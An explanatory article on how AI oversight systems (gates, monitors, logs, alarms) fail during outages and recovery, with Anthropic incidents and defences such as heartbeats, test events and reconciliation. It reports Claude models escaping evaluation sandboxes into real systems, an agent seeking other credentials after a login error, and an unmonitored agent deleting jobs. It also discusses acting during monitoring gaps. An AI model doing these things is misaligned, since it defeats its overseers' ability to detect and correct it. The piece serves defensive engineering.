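# Security weak points of AI oversight infrastructure during outages, failover and recovery

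## What does AI oversight infrastructure consist of, and what does it promise?

AI oversight infrastructure consists of the systems that record, judge, report, block and stop the actions of AI systems. Much of it exists because of AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other software on a person's behalf. AI companies now use agents on their own code and computing clusters, where one bad command can do a lot of damage before anyone looks at it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier.

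Oversight infrastructure consists of software, the computers and networks it runs on, and a few people at the end of the process. It should uphold certain guarantees, such as "every deployment action needs approval first", but these may lapse when parts of it crash, fall behind, run on backups or need repair. An attacker or a misbehaving AI system has the most to gain from acting during such a lapse. Following a single action through the infrastructure helps show which guarantees depend on which parts.

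### One action, from proposal to response

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by matching their names against a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

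The command begins as a tool call, a structured request from the model for a program to do something. A gate, which is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, can still stop the command at this point. In Claude Code's auto mode, the gate is a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, skip it, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands like the deletion go to the classifier. It first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, tuned towards blocking, and then reconsiders anything it flagged, this time reasoning in writing. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action.

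When a gate refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and may try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code halts the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it terminates the process. This is a simple stop mechanism, a way to halt a running AI system or withdraw its access. Other stop mechanisms revoke the agent's keys or cut its network connection. Stop mechanisms should not depend on the gate, because they have to work even on an agent that no gate has ever flagged.

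If the gate wrongly allows the deletion, a recorder writes down the request, the model's output, the command and its result. A transport system, typically a queue, moves that entry off the machine running the agent. A monitor, a program or model that judges recorded or proposed actions and raises alerts, checks the entry and flags that the user never clearly asked to delete the shared branches. Storage keeps the entry and the verdict. A person receives the alert, reads the record, restores the branches and looks for similar deletions.

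Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's AI agents. Models review agent activity after the fact, a second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises what remains, and researchers read the most worrying cases and escalate some of them. Staff who confirm a problem may undo its consequences, search for similar actions, add a security patch and change how the company trains later models. People do most of the investigating, partly in person. If an AI system tampered badly with the company's messaging service, Anthropic expects that staff would probably notice and could switch to another one.

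*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same arrangement for a generic AI developer, pieced together from public disclosures. It includes logging, automated flagging, filters, summaries and a limited human audit, plus human approval for many commands and restricted environments for at least some agents. The paper cautions that any particular company may differ from this description. Real systems merge some of these parts and split others.

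### Checks before an action, reviews after it

The gate and the review chain do different jobs, and developers list them separately. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse. "Offline" here means that the monitoring happens afterwards, not that the system is disconnected.

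When the reviewing monitor goes down, agents keep working, but problems are detected later. A deletion that would have been reported within hours goes unnoticed until the monitor returns. If the record is intact, the monitor can then work through the backlog. Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2026, when it used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations for models that had broken out of their sandboxes (walled-off test environments). It found no breakouts to outside systems among evaluations run in its own sandbox tooling, though it did find misconfigurations that models had used. An hour without recording is worse than an hour without review, because a later search like this one needs transcripts.

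Delay is tolerable only for damage that people can undo. Anthropic's risk update calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for unrecoverable actions. Carlucci and colleagues similarly define loss of control as a state where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes *in time* to prevent serious harm, so a correct alert can still be useless if it arrives too late.

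When the gate is down, the agent is still waiting for an answer, so the action must immediately either go ahead unchecked or be held. An action taken while a required check is absent is an unmonitored action. Holding the action leaves agents idle and annoys engineers, and it can do more harm if the action was an urgent repair. Reviewers may discover an unmonitored action later, but they cannot recall an email or file that has already been sent.

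Anthropic's most recent addition is a gate. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, through a third party's misconfigured test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It announces a classifier that checks in real time for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier detects this behaviour, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

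That design makes judging, blocking, stopping and alerting all depend on one detector. It is quick, but if the detector goes down, all four fail together, leaving only the environment's own restrictions and any later review.

Automated gates have also spread well beyond the laboratories. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made the classifier the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code on every plan.

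### The guarantees

Put plainly, the machinery makes six promises:

- Coverage: every action that ought to face a check does face it.
- A complete record: there is an entry for every action, and nobody has altered or removed any.
- Timely alerts: news of a serious finding reaches a person who can act on it, while acting still helps.
- Prior approval: actions of certain kinds do not happen until a gate or a person has approved them.
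- The ability to stop: authorised people can halt an agent or withdraw its access at any moment, including a moment when other parts are down.
- Integrity of policy and permissions: the rules and access rights in force are the ones that authorised people chose.

These promises can fail separately. If the recorder is down, a gate may still approve and refuse correctly, but nobody can prove afterwards that it did. If the alert system is down, the record may be flawless but go unread. Policy integrity differs because its failure undermines the other promises without any part appearing broken. For example, a gate with the wrong rules still responds promptly.

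New rules also take time to reach running sessions. An administrator can forbid auto mode across an organisation, but according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, before version 2.1.251 a session already in that mode stayed in it until the session ended. In newer versions, a session leaves the mode once it receives the setting from an administrator's source. Anthropic is also building controls to keep its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

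Public documents give the least detail about who is responsible for the last two promises. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published record names the controls that enforce policy, such as lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the policy. They also found no named holder of the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. They point out that the companies may well have people in these roles. But an outsider cannot check that anyone would be available to pause or restrict a deployment when needed.

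### Seven words for things going wrong

Engineers have standard terms for the states a system passes through when something breaks. Three of them, failing open, failing closed and failing static, describe a choice the designer makes either in advance or by accident, without thinking about it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A part is not doing its job at all | A lift is out of service |
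| Degraded mode | Operation with some parts missing, slow or replaced by weaker ones | A car runs on a small spare tyre, at reduced speed |
| Failover | The handing over of work from a failed component to a backup | A hospital's generator takes over in a power cut |
| Recovery | The period from the first repair until somebody has shown that the normal guarantees hold again | A town mends its water main but keeps telling people to boil water until clean samples come back |
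| Fail open | When a check is unavailable, the action proceeds without it | An electric door lock releases when the power goes, so anyone can walk through |
| Fail closed | When a check is unavailable, the system refuses or holds the action | A cash machine that cannot reach the bank pays out nothing |
| Fail static | When new instructions cannot arrive, the system keeps using the last known good ones, usually for a limited time | A shop's till loses its connection and goes on charging yesterday's prices |

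Failing static may be the least familiar failure mode. A gate that cannot fetch the current list of permissions uses its saved copy instead. Most work continues safely, but the gate also accepts any permission that somebody withdrew after the copy was saved. The time limit on the copy determines how long that error can last.

Claude Code's gate shows several of these behaviours in one product. Anthropic's server can review an agent's actions as part of the session's ordinary traffic. If the server does not review a session, perhaps because a company's own gateway drops the request, Claude Code fails over to sending separate requests to a classifier. If the server does not return an expected verdict on an action, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed", which means the gate fails closed. According to Anthropic's list of error messages,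 when the classifier is missing, the user sees a message that the named model "is temporarily unavailable, so auto mode cannot determine the safety of" the proposed action.

When auto mode is unavailable from the start, the session opens in manual mode and the user must approve most consequential actions. Whether that counts as a degraded mode depends on the user. Anthropic reports that people accept 93% of manual prompts and stop paying close attention after many clicks. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But a failover between auto mode's classifier and a tired person still changes what "approved" means, because they are different checks. Whether a gate should fail open or closed depends on the guarantee at stake.

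### How much of the year is the chain broken?

A service that is available 99.9% of the time sounds dependable. It may be down for about 8.8 hours a year. The review chain, however, needs all its parts at once. Take the five mechanical ones (recording, transport, judgement, storage and alert), give each an availability of 99.9%, and assume that they fail independently of one another. The probability that all five are up at a given moment is the product of the separate probabilities:

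0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The full oversight chain works 99.5% of the time, so at least one part is down for about 44 hours a year. For the whole chain to reach 99.9% availability, each part would need to reach 99.98%, which allows less than two hours of downtime per part a year. These figures don't account for the person at the end of the chain, who is unavailable while asleep.

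The assumption that the five parts fail independently is doubtful, because they may well share a data centre, a network or a login system. A common-cause failure, one fault that disables several components meant to be independent, can then take them down together. This reduces a chain's total downtime because the broken hours overlap. Five parts that always failed together would be down 8.8 hours a year instead of 44. For backups, shared failures increase downtime, and by a much larger factor. Two independent monitors, each up 99.9% of the time, are both down for about half a minute a year, but if they always fail together, they are both down for 8.8 hours.

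The total also doesn't show how long each gap lasted. One long weekend and five thousand half-minute interruptions both add up to roughly 44 hours. Short interruptions barely affect a reviewing monitor, provided the queue holds the entries until it returns, but a gate that fails open lets actions through during each one. Availability figures also include only the downtime that somebody noticed, whereas Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported.

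### Why accuracy does not cover those hours

Developers usually describe a monitor by its accuracy. Anthropic tested the auto-mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. The last sample is small. All three rates also exclude actions taken during an outage, because the classifier doesn't judge those actions, and a larger sample would not change that.

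Let *a* be the share of dangerous actions that a working monitor catches, and *u* the share of dangerous actions that happen while it is working. If actions missed during an outage are not reviewed later, the share caught overall is *a* × *u*. Suppose a monitor in the five-part chain caught 83%, as the classifier did on those 52 actions. With *u* at 0.995, the overall share is 82.6%, so the outages seem to make almost no difference.

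That comfort depends on dangerous actions being spread evenly across the year, and they may not be. Someone who wants to avoid detection will prefer the hours when detection is off. Breakdowns can also provoke risky behaviour without any ill will. Anthropic's August guidance for outside evaluators notes that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes them more likely to exceed their limits. Its incident log describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. If a fault that produces such errors also takes down the monitor, dangerous actions cluster in the unmonitored hours. If a tenth of them fall there, *u* drops to 0.9 and the overall share to about 75%. For an adversary who acts only during outages, the share is zero, whatever the value of *a*.

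There is already a way to measure how well AI agents tolerate faults, but the published work on agents has not yet applied it to their monitors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks twice, once normally and once with deliberate timeouts and error responses, and divided the second success rate by the first. The paper treats this ratio as separate from accuracy, and across 15 models it found that overall reliability had improved only a little while capability rose. A developer could test a monitor the same way, but the result would cover only incidental faults, because the paper does not consider anyone trying to exploit them.

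## How can monitoring stop without anyone noticing?

Availability figures leave out outages that nobody noticed. Monitoring is unusually prone to these because the person on call sees the same empty alert screen whether the monitor has detected nothing wrong or crashed last week.

An empty alert screen is more suspicious when alerts normally arrive often. If they arrive at random, at an average of *r* a day, a working monitor stays silent for *t* days with probability e^(−*rt*). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers. At that rate, a working pipeline would produce a blank day about once in three and a half years, so a single blank day is worth investigating. But a monitor that averages one alert a month is silent on 97% of days. As a rule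 of thumb, silence becomes suspicious (less than 5% likely if the monitor is working) after about three times the average interval between alerts, which for this monitor is three months. Monitors that guard against the worst events should almost never raise an alert, so their silence is little help in telling whether they still work.

Adding up alerts from many sources makes the loss of one source harder to notice. If fifty sources average one alert a week each and one drops out, the weekly total falls from 50 to 49, well within ordinary variation. Sampling has a similar effect. In July 2026, Anthropic's monitors covered some kinds of internal traffic in full, but only 0.2% of a large miscellaneous category. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating fell into that category. A single action there had a one-in-500 chance of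 review, so even a working monitor would nearly always have reported nothing about it, just as a broken one would. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring.

General lists of AI faults already include this problem. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware to agents, and lists "silent failure" as a typical fault of the monitoring layer.

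### Gray failure

Many backup schemes assume that a component either works or visibly halts, which engineers call fail-stop behaviour. In a 2017 paper on cloud systems, Peng (Ryan) Huang and colleagues described an exception called gray failure, in which a component passes its health check but appears broken to its users. The computer-science blog muratbuffalo (2019), in *Paper review. Gray Failure*, gives examples such as slow performance, random loss of network packets and memory leaks. A backup doesn't help in these cases because nothing triggers the switch to it.

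The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service whose test probes run inside the data centre and report no problems, while customers outside have spent an hour failing to get through an overloaded firewall. Both observations are correct, a situation Li and Huang (2024) call "differential observability" in *Gray Failure*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure cloud. They argue that such subtle faults tend to cause the major cloud breakdowns.

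A monitor of AI agents can stop working unnoticed at several points. Its health check may test only whether the program is running, which it can be even when the queue that feeds it has stalled. The judging model may time out on every request, and the surrounding code may count each timeout as "nothing found". Or the monitor may judge everything correctly but fail to save its alerts because the disk is full.

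When an ordinary service fails, its users eventually complain. A failed monitor is unlikely to draw complaints, because the people who read its alerts don't notice the absence of alerts they weren't expecting, and the people whose work it checks are interrupted slightly less often. A gate that wrongly allows everything may therefore go unnoticed for a year, while one that wrongly blocks everything will frustrate hundreds of engineers within minutes.

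One way to detect that monitoring has stopped is to have other parts of the system report it. Huang built a tool called Panorama that analyses a system's code and makes its components observe one another. In oversight infrastructure, the storage system should receive a verdict for every entry, so it could report when entries arrive without verdicts.

### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons. Until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 Risk Report, reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according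 to Anthropic, many vendors could not have screened out even the lower of its categories of attacker.

The cause was a single setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing from these platforms. The conversations stayed in storage, but nobody had a reason to search them.

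Most ordinary warning signs would have been absent. The classifiers presumably ran normally on other traffic, so a health check would have passed. The contractors had no reason to complain. The gap had existed since the day the safeguard launched, so the number of flags from these platforms had always been zero, and an alarm set to detect a sudden drop would not have gone off.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", without considering the human-feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic has since changed that rating to "low". An outside reader could hardly have corrected it at the time, because someone who has only the report's text can test the company's reasoning but can't discover a platform the company forgot to mention. *Review of the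 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a different part of the August report for the evaluation organisation METR, was also based only on the report's text.

An unnoticed gap in monitoring also makes other faults worse. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

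### What the later review could establish

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful potential uses.

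Sonnet 5 flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, and nearly all of the flagged transcripts had an innocent explanation. This is decent evidence that blatant misuse was rare, but weaker evidence that there was no misuse at all, for three reasons.

Only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random, were read. Even if none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 34 of the full set could be, at the usual 95% confidence level. This matters because, as Anthropic acknowledged, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken staff a few days at most, so it seems odd to have stopped at 30.

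Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short and serious help with a weapon would take sustained work over weeks. The newsletter thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on one step and that a single conversation could get them past it. Anthropic also says, when arguing for keeping customer data longer, that weapons development may consist of requests that each look harmless and only look dangerous together. A review that scores transcripts one by one could miss such a series.

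Finally, the review used a different detector from the one that was off, so it cannot show exactly which answers the original classifiers would have blocked. It can estimate how many harmful requests people made, though Sonnet 5 may have missed some.

All of this was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. In another case from the same Risk Report, Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That may be right, but ai.rud.is notes that the company has no monitoring record to check this against.

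The missing jobs exposed those agents. Chance played a similar part when Anthropic investigated odd behaviour in a recent model and found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of training data had not worked for several model generations, according to the report quoted by thezvi. A fourth case of a Claude model reaching real systems during a security evaluation dated from January 2026 but went undiscovered until August, after Anthropic had disclosed the other three in July. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find the four cases, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

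Anthropic rightly concluded from the classifier gap that "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company's methods for finding gaps missed this large one for eleven months, so they have probably missed smaller ones too.

### Heartbeats

The standard remedies all replace "no news is good news" with some positive sign that monitoring works. They detect different faults:

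| Fault | Heartbeat | Test event | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor has crashed | Detects it within minutes | Detects it at the next test | Detects it at the next comparison |
| The monitor is running but judging nothing | Only if the heartbeat depends on work done | Detects it | Detects it |
| Traffic on one path never reaches the monitor | Misses it | Detects it, if the path is on the test list | Detects it, if the path has its own record of actions |
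| The monitor approves everything | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Alerts never reach a person | Misses it | Only if the test covers delivery | Misses it |

A heartbeat is a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to a separate program, the watcher. When the messages stop, the watcher sends an alert, which a crashed monitor could not do itself.

The watcher needs some patience. Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1% of messages at random. An alarm after every missing message would go off falsely about 14 times a day, and people would soon ignore it. An alarm after three misses in a row would go off falsely about once in two years, and would still detect a crash within a few minutes. (Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true rate would be higher.)

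The main weakness of heartbeats is that they may come from a different piece of software than the one doing the work. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019), a paper on a tool for diagnosing storage failures, depicts the heartbeat process and the service process as separate parts of a component. If only the service process hangs, the heartbeats continue and the watcher detects no problem. It is better for the part that judges actions to send the heartbeat itself. Each heartbeat should include how many entries that part has judged since the last one and how long the oldest entry has been waiting. A count of zero and a growing wait then show that the monitor has stalled.

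A count of zero is ambiguous, however, because on a quiet night there may be nothing to judge. Even a good heartbeat shows only that the monitor handles what reaches it. Anthropic's classifiers could have sent perfect heartbeats for eleven months while the contractors' traffic bypassed them.

### Test events

A test event is a harmless violation that operators send through the system to check that it gets detected. For the branch deletion described earlier, a scripted agent could try to delete a dummy branch in a project that exists only for this purpose. The attempt should enter where real actions enter and pass through the same recorder and queue to the same monitor. During the test, a separate program waits for the alert and reports a failure if none arrives within, say, five minutes.

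It is important to start the test where real data enters the system. If operators insert the test directly into the monitor, they learn only that the monitor works, not whether real data reaches it.

Every path needs its own tests, because a gap may affect just one. Suppose one of 20 paths has a gap, and a program sends a test event down a randomly chosen path every 10 minutes. Each test has a 1-in-20 chance of hitting the path with the gap, so reaching it takes 20 tests on average, or about 200 minutes. But the chance that the gap is still untested after *n* tests is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 5% after 58 tests, or nearly ten hours.

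Testing the paths in a fixed order would shorten the average wait to 100 minutes and the maximum to 200. But anyone who learned the order could tell when a path would go untested for the next three hours. Reshuffling the order for each round of 20 is a reasonable compromise, with an average wait of about two hours and a maximum of six and a half. The timing is still somewhat predictable, because a path tested early in a round won't be tested again until the next one. For paths that carry especially dangerous actions, the simplest improvement is to test them more often.

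Any of these schedules would have been much better than eleven months, provided that the list included the human-feedback platforms, which it might not have. The February Risk Report did not count those platforms as a source of risk, and an engineer with the same understanding of the company would have left them off the list too. It is safer to generate the list from billing data or the model servers' network records, which include every path that consumes computing power, even those people have forgotten.

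A violation serves as a test of monitoring only if someone checks whether an alert follows. Red-teamers on those platforms sent requests that Sonnet 5 later flagged in 378 transcripts. Any of these could have revealed the gap, but the red-teamers were presumably studying the models' answers and had no reason to expect an alert.

Test events have other limits:

- They must be blatant. If a working monitor catches only 90% of them, 144 tests a day produce 14 false failures. But a monitor that catches every blatant violation may still miss subtle ones, so passing the test says little about accuracy.
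- They can miss short gaps. A ten-minute gap on one of the 20 paths has only a 5% chance of meeting a test.
- They need careful labelling. Staff must be able to discard the resulting alerts, but if the label travels with the event, the monitor's code may treat tests differently from real actions, and an attacker who copied the label could have a real alert thrown away. A separate, protected list of test events avoids both problems.
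- They use up attention. A person who receives 144 test alerts a day will stop reading alerts, which is the alert fatigue that Lin and Zhang also list as a monitoring fault. A program can confirm most of the tests, with perhaps one a day going all the way to a human.

Computing load is probably a smaller obstacle. The tool in *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* ran 100 monitors at 30-second intervals and reduced the storage system's peak throughput by 2.42%. A test that requires a large model to read a long transcript would use more computing each time, but running one every ten minutes would add very little to any large AI developer's traffic.

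### Reconciliation

Accountants compare a company's books with its bank statement and investigate any payment that appears in only one. Oversight infrastructure can check actions the same way. The system that carries out an action, such as a code server or a cluster's scheduler, gives it a unique number and records it in its own list. The monitor records its verdict under the same number. Every hour, a third program compares the two lists, allows time for entries still in the queue, and reports each action that has no verdict.

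Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of verdicts covers all the traffic, unlike test events, so it can find a gap of a few minutes. On the human-feedback platforms, the contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a comparison at the end of the first day would have shown roughly that many exchanges and no verdicts.

The program should compare individual numbers instead of totals, because a monitor that skips a hundred actions and judges another hundred twice will produce a matching total. Sampling makes this comparison harder because most actions then have no verdict by design. With a 0.2% sample, a million actions should yield about 2,000 verdicts, give or take 90. A fault that removes 1% of the traffic lowers this by only 20, which is too few to notice. Separate totals for each path make such a fault easier to detect. A path with 10,000 actions should yield about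 20 verdicts, and a working monitor would almost never produce zero. Better still, the system can record which actions it selected for review, which makes the comparison exact again.

Reconciliation depends on its two lists being independent. If one flag removes an action from both, they will still match. Reconciliation can also miss actions if the executing system's list has gaps, as some of Microsoft's security logs did in 2024. This is a reason to take the list of actions from as close to their effects as possible. In the case of the deleted jobs, for instance, the agents' activity was missing from Anthropic's monitoring, but a scheduler ordinarily has to keep track of which jobs it has removed and on whose authority.

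Reconciliation happens after the fact, and it checks that a verdict exists but not whether the verdict makes sense. A monitor that returns "harmless" for every input will pass every comparison, so reconciliation needs test events as well.

### A separate alarm channel

Each of these methods ends in an alarm that has to reach someone while other systems are down. If the watcher runs on the same cluster as the monitor, one power failure stops both. If it posts to a company chat service that relies on a login system that is down, nobody receives the alarm. In June 2025, an outage of Google's cloud service also disabled the status page that should have announced it.

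The watcher should therefore run on different machines, preferably with a different provider, and need only credentials it already holds. It should reach people by a route that needs none of the company's own systems, such as a phone call. Because people rarely use this route, it can break unnoticed, so it needs its own heartbeats and test events. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, usually with two watchers that check each other and a person who expects a test call every morning. People are not very good at noticing a call that doesn't come, so it helps if the phone sounds an alarm when the call is overdue.

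For a backup alarm channel, independence from the main channel matters more than reliability. Suppose the main channel is up 99.9% of the time and the company has two options for a backup. The first is also up 99.9% of the time, but it shares a login system with the main channel, and faults in that system cause a tenth of the main channel's downtime. Both channels are then down together for about 53 minutes a year. The second is a cheap service that is up only 99% of the time but shares nothing with the main channel, which reduces the joint downtime to about 5 minutes a year. That figure assumes the two services share nothing, which nobody can be sure of in practice.

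The flag on the human-feedback platforms broke the same principle in a simpler way, because one setting controlled both the check and the evidence that the check was off. Whoever is allowed to set such a flag, setting it should send an alert through a channel that the flag cannot disable. Anthropic says there are some simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, and thezvi similarly argues that nobody should be able to do so without "a big neon sign and loud alarm". The alert should also repeat, perhaps weekly, for as long as the flag remains set, because a single message in May 2025 would have been easy to forget by June.

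## What happens to the record when logging fails?

Stored transcripts let Anthropic review its eleven-month gap afterwards, but the recorder can fail too, as can the storage behind it. For each entry that the log cannot accept, the software has four options:

- Stop the work, by refusing any action that the system cannot record. The record stays complete, but agents sit idle.
- Hold the entries in a buffer, a temporary store that passes them on once the log works again. The record is late but complete, unless the buffer fills up.
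- Drop the entries. Agents carry on, and the record has a gap.
- Keep a sample, such as one entry in a hundred. This still shows roughly what the agents were doing, but it will probably miss any particular action.

Many systems start with a buffer and turn to another option when it is full. Designers have to decide which entries a full buffer loses. If it overwrites the oldest, the record loses the beginning of the outage, which may show what caused it. If it drops new entries, the record ends when the buffer fills. Either way, one busy agent can crowd out the evidence about the others, so it is sensible to give each agent its own share of the space.

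### Software that stops when it cannot log

Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT (Transact-SQL)* lists three settings that an administrator can choose from for when the SQL Server database cannot write to its audit log. CONTINUE, the default, keeps the database running without retaining audit records. SHUTDOWN stops the whole server. FAIL_OPERATION blocks only the actions that require an audit entry. Something like FAIL_OPERATION looks best for AI agents, because file searches could continue while deletions wait.

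Even the strict settings may lose some entries. By default, SQL Server can let a second pass before it processes an audit entry, so a crash could lose a second's worth of entries. To guarantee a record of every action, the system has to write the entry before it acts. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, has a mode close to this. Debian's *audit.go*, a copy of part of the Kubernetes source code, describes three modes. One sends entries in batches, one makes each request wait while its entry is written to the log, and the strictest also rejects a request if logging fails when the request arrives.

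Windows can halt the entire computer when it fails to log a security event. This setting is off by default, and Microsoft's documentation page, *Audit*, warns that an attacker could force a shutdown by generating a flood of events, and that the sudden halt could damage data irreparably. The setting has also failed to work. Microsoft had to fix a fault in which a full disk did not trigger the halt, because Windows treated "disk full" and "log full" as separate events. The computer kept running without recording anything, even though its administrator had set it to halt. The only way to be sure that such a setting works is to fill a test machine's disk and check that the machine halts.

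HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and access keys, is designed to stop responding to requests when none of its enabled log destinations can record them, according to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*. A second destination can keep Vault responding if the first returns an error, since one successful write is enough, but if the first hangs, Vault hangs too.

HashiCorp's *Recover from a blocked audit scenario while using local syslog socket* covers a case in which Vault's only log destination has failed. Vault then rejects even the command to disable that destination, so operators must repair it first. If halting an agent means asking Vault to revoke its keys, a broken log could block that request too. Staff therefore need a way to stop agents that does not depend on logging.

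### What the standard requires

The US standards agency NIST publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures that federal agencies and many companies use. Its measure for failed logging, AU-5, requires an organisation to alert chosen people within a chosen time, and to take any additional actions it has chosen. NIST's examples of such actions are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and no longer generating records. An organisation may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert.

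AU-5 has five optional extensions. NIST's baselines are standard sets of measures for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and according to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, the high baseline includes two of the extensions, a warning before storage fills up and real-time alerts for certain failures. No baseline includes the other three, which are limiting network traffic to what the log can hold, shutting down or reducing service when logging fails, and keeping an alternative log.

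A high-impact system can satisfy AU-5 while overwriting its oldest evidence, as long as someone receives an alert. AU-5 requires organisations to decide how to respond when logging fails, but it does not guarantee a complete record. Outsiders learn very little from an AI developer's claim that it complies unless the developer also publishes the details that AU-5 leaves it to choose.

Some guidance is stricter. ATO Pathways, a site with security configuration rules, has one for SQL Server 2014 that requires the database to shut down when auditing fails, unless availability is paramount. But according to the rule, systems that put the audit trail first will mostly be outside the most critical category. The systems where a missing record would matter most may therefore be the most likely to keep running without one.

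The early warning is worth using in more systems than the high baseline covers. In July 2024 the log forwarders at the UK's Ministry of Justice (2024) returned errors because they could not add entries to their buffer. Engineers restarted them, and some logs flowed for a few minutes before the error returned. Twenty-four minutes after declaring an incident, the engineers noted that the log store had run out of disk space, and enlarging it took another 40 minutes. An alarm when the store was 80% full would probably have prevented the incident.

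### How long a buffer lasts, and how long it takes to empty

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 events a second, each logged as a 2 KB entry. During a two-hour outage, a central queue would have to hold 72 million entries, or 144 GB. That fits on one ordinary disk, so space is not much of an obstacle.

Buffers on individual machines are often much smaller. If 100 machines share the load equally, each produces 200 KB a second. An older Microsoft logging agent has a 100 MB buffer by default, which would fill in about eight minutes. Its maximum of 1.5 GB would last just over two hours. According to a post on Dynatrace Community, a user forum, the Dynatrace monitoring product has a limit of 10 MiB, which would fill in less than a minute.

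A recorder running out of space could shrink its entries instead of dropping them. Each shortened entry might fit into 50 bytes if it held only the action's number, type and time, the agent's name and a short fingerprint of the full entry. Two hours of these entries would take only 36 MB on each machine, well within the older Microsoft agent's default. Investigators could then at least see that a deletion took place and which agent was responsible. In its text on alternative logs, NIST accepts a backup that records only part of what the main log does.

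A buffer also helps only if the log later accepts its contents. According to Windows Report's *Azure Monitor Alert*, Microsoft planned to pause uploads from its older agent, which it was about to retire, for 12 hours on 26 January 2026, and confirmed that any data cached during the pause would be permanently lost.

Emptying the buffer takes longer than filling it, because new events keep arriving. If the restored system handles 12,000 events a second, 10,000 of those are new and only 2,000 come from the backlog. Catching up takes 72 million ÷ 2,000 = 36,000 seconds, or 10 hours. In general:

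catch-up time = length of outage × arrival rate ÷ (capacity − arrival rate)

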